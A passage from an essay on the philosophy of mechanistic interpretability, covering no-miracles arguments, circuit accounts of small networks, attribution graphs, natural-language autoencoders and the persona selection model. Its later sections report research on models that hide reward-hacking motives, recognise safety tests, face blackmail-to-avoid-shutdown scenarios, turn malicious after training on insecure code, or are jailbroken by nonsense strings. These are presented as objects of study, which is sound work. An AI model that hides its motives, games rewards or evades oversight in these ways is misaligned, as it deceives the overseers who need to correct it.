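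Putnam reviewed *Representing and Intervening* for the *London Review of Books* and objected to how the argument describes what the experimenter uses, writing that "what we manipulate does not carry its own description". One physicist may describe an experiment as manipulating electromagnetic fields, and another may describe it as manipulating forces that act at a distance. Both succeed, so their success doesn't show which description is right.

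This objection is particularly strong for steering vectors, because only the description is in doubt. Hacking's argument is more helpful when a researcher uses one part of a network to learn about another. For example, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that `@@` would disrupt line-breaking by diverting the attention of the heads that help measure a line. This is good evidence that the heads have this effect, even if the rest of the team's account of counting is wrong.

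### Applying the argument to networks twice

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply Putnam's argument to both the network and the researcher's account of it. They use "ur-explanation" for the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher trying to find this explanation needs some reason to think that it exists and that she has come close to it.

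Their argument about the network goes as follows.

1. Trained networks make very accurate predictions about data they have never processed before.
2. This would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world that the data came from.
3. So they contain representations of that structure, and their computations over these representations make up an ur-explanation.

Their argument about the researcher's account has the same form.

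1. The account accurately predicts the network's activations at every layer.
2. The activations are representations. They carry information about some property, the network uses that information, and a researcher can make the network mistake one input for another by swapping them.
3. It would be a great coincidence if accounts regularly succeeded in this way without resembling the ur-explanation.
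4. So there is reason to believe that the account approximately matches the ur-explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi need both steps because they require a mechanistic explanation to be "ontic", meaning that it refers only to real entities. In their example, someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation is causal but not ontic, because there is no aether. They admit that nobody has a direct test of whether a feature in a network is real, so they infer that it is real from the success of explanations that mention it.

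#### Does the network contain an explanation?

*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) revises a version of the no-miracles argument for AI that the same philosophers published in 2024. They originally argued that anyone who accepts Putnam's argument for scientific theories should accept a similar argument for successful AI systems.

They had to deal with three differences between a network and a theory. First, a network contains no sentences that could be true or false, so they replaced "approximately true" with "accurate", in the way a map can be accurate. Second, some philosophers think that a scientific model represents something only because a person intends it to. The reply to these philosophers was that patterns in a brain can represent things without anyone intending it, and that patterns in a network may do the same. Third, it is hard to find anything in a network that counts as a theory.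 But scientists don't make predictions from a theory alone either. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted the existence of Neptune, he used Newton's laws together with estimated masses, approximations and a rule about planetary distances that turned out to be false in general. His success therefore supported the accuracy of the whole combination more than the truth of each part.

Their main example was AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. They argued that the system would be unlikely to predict shapes so well if it systematically misrepresented how proteins fold. This is plausible, but the argument doesn't show how the system represents proteins, so it doesn't help a researcher choose between two accounts of its internals. Since the claim is comparative, an antirealist who finds the conclusion about AI absurd can treat that absurdity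 as another reason to reject Putnam's argument.

The 2026 version of the argument infers only "quasi-representations", internal states that would count as representations if they were about something. Its proponents think this weaker conclusion makes the argument more plausible and allows antirealists to accept it. *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (Kieval, 2026) rejects the stronger conclusion for general-purpose networks, partly because their users don't do the interpretive work that normally connects a scientific model with its subject. Quasi-representations may be enough for an engineer who wants to explain how a model refuses a question. She needs internal states that play the right causal role, but she doesn't need to settle whether those states are about danger.

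The premise about success also has to exclude networks that memorise answers, which could get every question in a finite test right without learning anything general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and add that some networks may rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. They therefore stress success on new data. Such success suggests that a network has learned some structure, but doesn't show which one. Li and colleagues' bracket networks were almost equally accurate on new strings of the familiar kind, but went on to follow different rules.

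#### Does the researcher's account match it?

The strongest point in favour of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument is its strict standard for explanations. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an account and a network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. An account that implies activations $s_i$ at layer $i$ is explanatorily faithful to the extent that $s_i$ is close to the network's actual activations $x_i$ at every layer. Many accounts that predict outputs well would fail this test, so their existence doesn't count against the argument.

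A stricter test also makes passing better evidence of truth when few accounts are true. In the less favourable example above, 7 per cent of accounts were true, and false accounts passed the test 30 per cent of the time. If an account had to pass at three layers, and a false one had an independent 30 per cent chance at each, only 2.7 per cent of false accounts would pass. If true accounts still passed 90 per cent of the time, the proportion of passing accounts that are true would rise from about 18 to about 70 per cent. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because an alignment map flexible enough to make a false account fit one layer may make it fit the others too.

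Even an account that meets all three conditions for a representation can be wrong about the route. Makelov and colleagues' small network has activations $(x,0,x)$ and returns $2h_2+h_3$. Consider again the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$:

- It carries information about $x$, because its value is always proportional to $x$.
- The network seems to use it. Removing it changes the activations to $(x/2,\,-x/2,\,x)$, and the output drops from $x$ to 0.
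- Patching it makes the network mistake the input 1 for the input 5.

In every normal run, however, $h_3$ carries the number to the output. A researcher who believed that the halfway direction carried the number could predict its value perfectly and pass all three tests. She would discover the mistake only by reading the weights or by also intervening on $h_3$. So the argument needs the further premise that the researcher has tested the alternative routes.

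Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that a network's ur-explanation is unique. Their premises don't establish this, because a network's success might show that it has learned some real structure without showing that the structure has only one ideal description. They are more cautious about current evidence, and say that the significance levels researchers use may be much too weak. They add that some accounts do less well layer by layer, and noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

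### A network that adds on a clock

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a faithful account is the one that Nanda and colleagues published in 2023 for the modular-addition network. It is probably the best example a realist could choose. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3. The network treats each number as an angle, and in the simplest version each hour is 30 degrees. If $\theta_a$ is the angle for the number $a$, the account has three steps:

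1. The network turns $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, for example by
$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

For 8 + 7 the angles are 240 and 210 degrees, which add up to 450, or 90 after subtracting a full turn. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87. The network widens this gap by using several waves at once. If we add a wave that turns five times as fast, 3 scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1.

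Nanda and colleagues supported this account by examining the network's weights and activations and by ablating particular waves. Nobody had programmed the network to use trigonometry. If the account were badly wrong, finding the waves in the weights, the activations and the effects of ablation would be a remarkable coincidence. This is much stronger evidence than correct answers alone, since many different methods would produce those.

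The second step was less complete than the others. The researchers had checked the MLP on every possible input and argued that multiplying cosines and sines described its behaviour well, but they hadn't explained how it multiplied. One of them later guessed that it used the identity

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2}{4}-\frac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

with a series of straight lines in place of each square. A later study of modular-addition networks found something else: the MLP approximates an integral of trigonometric functions that comes out at the right value.

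A realist doesn't have to give up the original account because of this. The account was right about what enters and leaves the MLP, which was the part the researchers had tested. The guess about squares was wrong, but it would also have been consistent with these tests. Success layer by layer is much stronger evidence about the results one layer passes to the next than about how a layer produces them.

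### Three accounts of group multiplication

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the clock account to a much wider range of tasks. They trained small networks to multiply elements of a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards in five slots. For that group, the network receives two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing $b$ and then $a$, written $ab$. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

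#### Matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda explained the networks with representation theory, which describes the members of a group as matrices. A representation gives each member $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ such that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. For the cards, we can use a table of five rows and five columns, with a 1 in row $k$ and column $i$ if the card in slot $i$ moves to slot $k$, and a 0 otherwise. On their account, the network turns the two inputs into matrices, multiplies the matrices in its hidden layer, and converts the result back into a member of the group. It can do the last step by giving each possible answer $c$ the score

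$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With the card matrices, this score counts how many cards $ab$ and $c$ send to the same slot. The right answer scores 5 and every other answer scores 3 or less. The networks use irreducible representations, which can't be split into smaller ones, and one of these gives the same scores minus 1.

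Addition on a clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations, so Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's account explained the earlier result as well as their own. They gave four lines of evidence for it, and a realist in 2023 could reasonably have cited it as a success.

#### Cosets

Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and arrived at a different mechanism, based on cosets. Of the 120 rearrangements, 24 leave the card in slot 1 where it is, and these form a smaller group within the larger one. Its cosets divide all 120 rearrangements into five equal classes, according to where the first card ends up.

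A network can find out which class $ab$ belongs to without multiplying any matrices. To tell whether the card in slot 1 ends up in slot 3, it needs to know only the slot to which $b$ moves that card and the slot from which $a$ fills slot 3. If these are the same slot, the card ends up in slot 3. A hidden neuron can check this by giving each slot a different number and subtracting one number from the other, because the difference is zero exactly when the slots match. If the network then gives each possible answer a point for every card that answer sends to the right slot, the scores are the same as those from the matrices.

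The table compares the two accounts in this simplified case.

| Part of the network | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | built from the entries of $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ | depend only on the coset that $a$ or $b$ is in |
| Hidden layer | multiplies the two matrices | checks whether $ab$ is in a certain coset |
| Output | highest score for $c=ab$ | highest score for $c=ab$ |

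The accounts overlap more than they seem to. Let $t_j$ be the number that the neuron gives to slot $j$. For an input $b$ that moves the first card to slot $b(1)$, the neuron's weight is

$$t_{b(1)}=\sum_{j=1}^{5}t_j\,\rho(b)_{j1}.$$

A weight that depends only on a coset is also a sum of matrix entries. Finding matrix entries throughout the input weights is therefore evidence for both accounts, and researchers can't use the output scores to tell them apart either. The accounts differ about the hidden layer, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the two proposed mechanisms as mutually inconsistent. The coset account includes the group structure in the weights but not the claim that the network multiplies matrices.

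#### A combined account and a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained. Their own account combines the two. It keeps the representations and connects them to cosets through small sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. In the card example, these could be the five vectors that each stand for one slot. The combined account doesn't require the hidden layer to carry out a general matrix multiplication.

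They tested the account by turning it into a compact proof, which guarantees that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy without running it on every input. Trying all 14,400 pairs would also prove the network's accuracy, but this requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof has to use regularities in the weights. If the regularities that an account describes are absent, the proof guarantees little or no accuracy.

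The proofs gave strong evidence for the account in a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the team couldn't get a guarantee turned out not to fit the account. So an account that is true of one network may be false of another trained on the same task. This limits how much anyone can infer from an account's success in a few chosen networks.

Antirealists can point out that researchers published and then revised two apparently successful accounts in less than two years, even though the networks were tiny and anyone could inspect every weight. Realists can reply that parts of the accounts survived, since all three hold that the networks use the structure of the group, and representations appear in both the first account and the combined one. The multiplication step, which the evidence from weights and outputs tested least, did not survive. This supports a selective realism,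 on which we should believe each part of an account to the extent that experiments have tested that part. It gives little support to believing a whole account because of its overall success.

The proof also improves on the argument from success because it checks directly whether the weights have the structure that the account claims, so researchers don't have to judge whether a false account could succeed only by a miracle. But they have to find a separate proof for each network, and nobody has one for an account of how a large chat model refuses requests.

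### Are features the network's own units?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that we should be realists about features, by which they mean the variables in a network's computation. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose before they could find them. They leave open what form features take and don't assume that a sparse autoencoder finds them.

As autoencoders grew, a stronger view became influential: that a network computes entirely with directions in its activations, and that each direction stands for one concept a person could understand. If this is right, a large enough dictionary of features would completely describe the model, and someone could check the model's safety by reading through the dictionary. There is good evidence that many concepts correspond to directions and that changing these directions changes what models do, but this doesn't show that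 everything in a model works this way.

A direction could be a real part of the computation without standing for anything a person would recognise in the text. Many computer programs, for example, count how many times they have repeated a step. This counter is essential to the program but corresponds to nothing in its input or output. If a network had a similar variable, nobody could work out what it meant by reading the passages on which it is most active.

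Larger dictionaries may also match the features the network actually uses less closely. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. A larger autoencoder might instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red square". An even larger one could learn a feature for every example in its training data, which would let it reconstruct those activations perfectly without explaining anything about the network. A smaller reconstruction error therefore does not show that the dictionary is closer to the truth.

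Writing about minds in general, Dennett argued that a system can behave as if it knows something without having any part that represents that knowledge. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched thousands of continuations and found that the first leads to better results. The preference is real and has a cause, but perhaps no part of the program represents the reason for it. If a language model pursues a goal in this way, a complete list of its features might not include the goal.

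A feature's label can also seem to explain more than it does. Someone who says that a model recognises Arabic with its "Arabic feature" still has to explain what activates the feature. It might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also respond to grammar, and only in the second case would it respond to Arabic written in Latin letters.

These objections count against the stronger view more than against realism. The chess program has a real mechanism even if no single part of it represents a reason, and a counter is a real variable whether or not anyone can name it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept both points. Their principle of explanatory optimism, that people can understand most or all of the important workings of such systems, is a separate claim, because a network could have an ur-explanation that nobody ever understands. They call the principle a conjecture and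 offer no argument for it.

A pragmatist can use features without deciding whether they are the network's own units. Suppose that a vision model sorts pictures into red cubes, blue cubes, red eggs and blue eggs. One engineer describes it with two features, colour and shape, and another describes it with four, one for each kind of object. If the model treats pictures of the same kind alike, the second engineer can test a few of each kind instead of thousands, even if the model computes colour and shape separately. Her four features will be less helpful if somebody shows the model a green cube, because then it matters whether the model recognises a cube independently of its colour.

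The clearest examples of features that are a network's own units still come from small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition. Researchers could establish these because they knew the mathematics of the task and could try every input and check the account against every weight. For a large language model, they usually have only a dictionary of features, some labels, and a set of interventions that worked.

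## Replacement models, written explanations and psychological descriptions

Researchers who study large language models often work with accounts they know to be partly false or can't fully check. Anthropic has published several. Its attribution graphs trace the steps behind a single word of output, and its natural language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary sentences. Its persona selection model explains a chatbot's behaviour as that of a character with beliefs and preferences.

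### A stand-in for the network

Researchers draw an attribution graph by building a simpler model that imitates the network and studying that model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Circuit Tracing* for a small 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rewriting activations, it learns to produce what the MLPs would have added to them, using a few active features out of millions. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If $a_k$ lists the feature strengths at layer $k$, the transcoder's version of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

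$$\hat y_\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}W_{k\to\ell}\,a_k,$$

where the matrices $W$ hold what each feature contributes. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Haiku, 30 million features left an error of 21.7 per cent.

The network with its MLPs swapped out in this way is the replacement model. The best version for the small network predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. Ameisen and colleagues excluded tokens that the original predicted confidently or incorrectly, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, nobody would use the replacement model just to predict outputs, since running the original gives them exactly.

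To explain one output, the researchers adjust the replacement model to fit that prompt. They add an error term $e_\ell$ at each layer to make up whatever the transcoder missed, so that

$$y_\ell=\hat y_\ell+e_\ell$$

is the true MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they had in the original run. The adjusted model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but this is no evidence that the transcoder is any good. A transcoder that always returned zero would pass too, because the error terms would contain everything the MLPs did.

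The benefit of freezing these parts is that each feature's input becomes a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its connection to feature $t$. Each term in the sum is an arrow in the graph. The prompt's tokens and the error terms are also nodes, but no arrow leads to an error term, so the graph doesn't explain it.

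The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. The researchers therefore keep only the most influential nodes, typically a tenth of the total, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one set of paths that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. The last-digit path included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

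The final step is to intervene on the original network. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected if separate paths produce the two digits. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 could suggest that the model added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but by the same reasoning suppressing the 9 should have given 92, and it gave 91.

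### How closely the graphs match the network

Ameisen and colleagues report several measures of fidelity, which concern different things.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model picks the same next token (small model) | about 50% |
| Influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens, not to error terms (one representative graph) | 0.61 |
| Input to the important nodes that comes from explained sources (same graph) | 0.80 |
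| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction between predicted and actual effects, one layer after an intervention | about 0.8 |

The last measure is 1 when two effects point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It falls with each further layer, and the predicted sizes of the effects become much less accurate than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adjusted model to a local approximation of a curve. For example, the tangent to $x^2$ at $x=3$ equals the curve at that point, but it gives 15 instead of 16 at $x=4$ and 27 instead of 36 at $x=6$.

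Some of the errors are easy to locate. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but it can't show why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. An older explanation based on induction heads covers that step. For the same reason, the graph can't show how the model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

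The cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps that the network takes. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder that works one layer at a time showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other, so the shorter path is false if the network contains that loop.

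An attribution graph is therefore best treated as an idealisation. The frozen attention and merged steps are deliberate falsehoods that make the graph readable, while the error terms mark what it leaves out. A user can believe an arrow if an intervention on the original network supports it. Ameisen and colleagues treat unchecked arrows as hypotheses, and they admit that their checks are coarse. They usually changed several features at once, tried different layers, and reported the layer with the largest effect.

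They also kept attention frozen during the interventions. A successful test therefore shows what a feature does while the attention patterns stay fixed. If an engineer suppressed the same feature in a working chat model, those patterns would change, so she would have to repeat the experiment without freezing attention. She could use the software library presented in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which draws these graphs and runs interventions. Its developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

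### Turning activations into sentences

Reading an attribution graph takes time and training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method whose results anyone can read. The method uses two additional copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single list of activations and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original activations from those paragraphs alone.

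Training improves both copies by reducing the reconstruction error. If $h$ is the original list, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average over many texts, the score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained versions reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

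This formula does not reward an explanation for being true. If the verbaliser always wrote "this text is about penguins" when the activations indicated danger, the reconstructor would learn to map that sentence back to those activations, and the pair would get a perfect score.

The explanations are readable mainly because of how training begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these descriptions, which was enough for a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In early runs without this stage, the verbaliser sometimes drifted into garbled text while its score went up. The researchers accept that the descriptions, which were one model's guesses about another, introduced unknown biases.

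The two copies might develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French before reconstruction. The score fell only slightly, so little of the information depended on exact wording or order. However, the penguin code would survive all these changes, because a good translation would still mention penguins. The test can therefore detect a message hidden in the wording, but it can't show that what the explanations say is true.

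### Invented details

Many of the explanations contain plainly false claims. An explanation of activations from a poem about a carrot included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that was not in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to extract the verbaliser's claims about the input text and check them. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those on a related subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, perhaps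 because a wrong detail about Korean history still gives the reconstructor the correct topic.

These falsehoods differ from idealisations because nobody chose them and nothing marks where they are. A user can catch an invented quotation by comparing it with the prompt, but she has no similar record for checking a claim like "the model suspects a trick". She also can't use the error rates for claims about the prompt to estimate how often claims like this one are wrong.

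Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested some explanations by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 completes "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the explanation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse and some cheese, reconstructed activations from both versions and used the difference as a steering vector. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". They describe the steering as successful roughly half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. When they instead replaced the original activations with the reconstruction from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme.

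The mouse experiment could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment makes this kind of explanation less likely. Opus 4.6 received instructions that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token in the instructions, and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit didn't favour any particular number, so it probably changed something the model uses to choose. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

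### Does a model know it is being tested?

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and in some runs it expressed no suspicion, yet the explanations included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario". *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that explanations indicated awareness of being tested in 16 per cent of cases on a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent on real user conversations.

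Nobody can check these percentages against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at whether the percentages moved in the expected direction. They rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when the researchers steered it away. On all eleven tests that the researchers rewrote to be more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

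These results are good evidence that the explanations track something about testing, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is in a test, because it could represent the idea of a test without believing it is in one. Two of 50 conversations from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool also counted as aware, and both were discussions of how to design evaluations.

The percentages also depend on an arbitrary rule. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted it as aware if even one explanation indicated awareness. If each explanation has an independent chance $p$ of doing so by mistake, the share of conversations wrongly counted is

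$$1-(1-p)^{50}.$$

With $p$ at one in 1,000, that is 5 per cent. The method can also miss real cases. On the blackmail test it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, and suspicion was missing even from explanations of tokens next to an open statement of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

### Finding a hidden motive

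An auditing exercise shows how much such unreliable explanations help an investigator. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide the reason. An automated investigator succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting documented biases.

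Investigators that had the written explanations, but no access to the training data, won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Without the explanations, they won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The explanations helped investigators connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. When investigators could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they found the invented study quickly and gained nothing from the explanations.

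The verbaliser in this exercise started as a copy of the target model, so its own weights already contained information about the Oxford study. When its output mentioned the study, that information might have come from the target's activations or from the verbaliser's own weights. Either way, the investigator learns what information the target contains, but the source matters a good deal if she wants to claim that the target was thinking about the study while it wrote the recipe.

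Explanations work best as leads that someone then checks by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its explanations mentioned Russian well before the first obvious clue in the prompt, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without comment. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which has different weaknesses, supported this.

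This is instrumental use with a narrow query class. The engineer can use the explanations to ask which themes deserve a closer look, or whether one version of a test arouses more suspicion than another. She has little reason to believe any single sentence in them, so she shouldn't give one to the lawyers as the cause of last Tuesday's failure. The explanations also take too much compute for the monitor that the company wants. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

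### The assistant as a character

Engineers also predict chatbots' behavior in psychological terms, for example by saying that a model wants to please the user. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents a theory of when such descriptions work. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including novels, speeches and forum arguments. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, it has to keep track of what each one wants. Marks and colleagues propose that the model learns to simulate many such characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say that others had the idea before them.

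The formal version in *The persona selection model* treats later training as evidence about who the Assistant is. When a developer trains the model to give reply $y$ to message $x$, each possible persona gains or loses weight according to how likely it was to reply in that way:

$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y)\propto P(\text{persona})\,P(y\mid x,\text{persona}).$$

Suppose the Assistant starts with a 95 per cent chance of being helpful and a 5 per cent chance of being malicious. A helpful programmer inserts a security flaw 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one does so half the time. After one example of flawed code, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is

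$$\frac{0.05\times0.5}{0.05\times0.5+0.95\times0.01}\approx 72\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but the effect has been observed. Models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, both personas are about equally likely to provide it, so the examples are weak evidence about the Assistant's character, and models trained on them don't become generally malicious.

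The theory also accounts for stranger results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. Most of these findings came before the post, so they support the theory less than correct predictions made in advance would.

### Evidence from interventions

Marks and colleagues cite several experiments on the internals of networks. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training had made the model malicious. Strengthening the feature made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and steering along them produced the corresponding behaviour.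 Lu and colleagues (2025) identified a direction that separates the Assistant from other personas. When they steered a model along it, away from the Assistant, the model responded as if it had forgotten that it was an AI. The direction already existed before the models were trained as assistants.

These experiments are evidence that chatbots reuse features learned from text about people, and that those features affect behaviour, but they don't establish that the network simulates a character. A feature for sarcasm could influence both a novel's dialogue and a chatbot's answers without the network keeping any model of who is speaking. Marks and colleagues also warn that researchers may notice reused features more often because those are easier to interpret than new ones.

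Some model behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. Models with advanced maths skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and near-nonsensical strings can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C, either because the author doesn't know better or because the author intended the mistake. In their view, only text with some purpose other than portraying the character would count against the theory. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute from behaviour alone, because human-like replies support it and strange ones can always be attributed to an author with limited skill.

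### Beliefs without a believer

Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the network that produces it. They question attributing beliefs and goals to the network, but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a story. A person watching *Hamlet* can use Hamlet's doubts about the ghost to predict what he will do next, without supposing that the actor shares those doubts. Similarly, an engineer who learns that the Assistant dislikes harmful requests can predict that it will also object to being retrained to accept them.

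The theory explains expressions of emotion in the same way. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse at the same time. According to the theory, it expressed panic because the network predicts how a human would react in the Assistant's place. This doesn't imply that anything feels panic, or that panic caused the worse reasoning. A difficult position in the game might have caused both the expression and the worse reasoning. To find out, a researcher would have to intervene on whatever represents panic while keeping the position the same.

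Marks and colleagues recommend treating the Assistant as though it has moral status, whether or not it does. They base this on predictions about the network's behavior. Most human characters believe that they deserve consideration, so a network may portray a mistreated Assistant as resentful, and a resentful character might sabotage its developer. Training the Assistant to deny having moral status could backfire, because the network might infer that the Assistant is lying. Whether an AI system is conscious is a separate question, and Anthropic considers AI consciousness plausible but highly uncertain.

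Psychological descriptions can therefore be taken literally in some parts and used only for prediction in others. Experiments have tested the claim that a certain feature exists and makes the model more sycophantic, so someone can take that claim literally. Talk of what the Assistant believes or resents is better used to predict what the Assistant would do, without assuming that it is literally true. A follower of Dennett could go further and call the Assistant's beliefs real patterns if they shorten the description of its behaviour.

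Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. On another, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them. Both views give the same predictions for ordinary conversations. But if the network has its own goals and gets a chance to act on them, an engineer who asks only what the Assistant would do could be badly wrong.

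## How researchers justify relying on accounts they do not fully believe

Researchers who use an attribution graph or a written explanation seldom claim that all of it is true. They usually defend it by pointing to what it lets them do, and some add that safety problems must be addressed before a complete account is available. Other researchers reply that people can't tell when a tool they don't understand will stop working, and that complete understanding may be achievable sooner than it seems.

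### Measured success

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, gives the fullest defence of relying on partial understanding. The company's interpretability team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but was disappointed by the progress that it and others had made. The team now starts from a practical goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests, and then chooses a "proxy task", a smaller problem on today's models where researchers can measure success. It tries simple methods first and develops complicated ones only if those fail.

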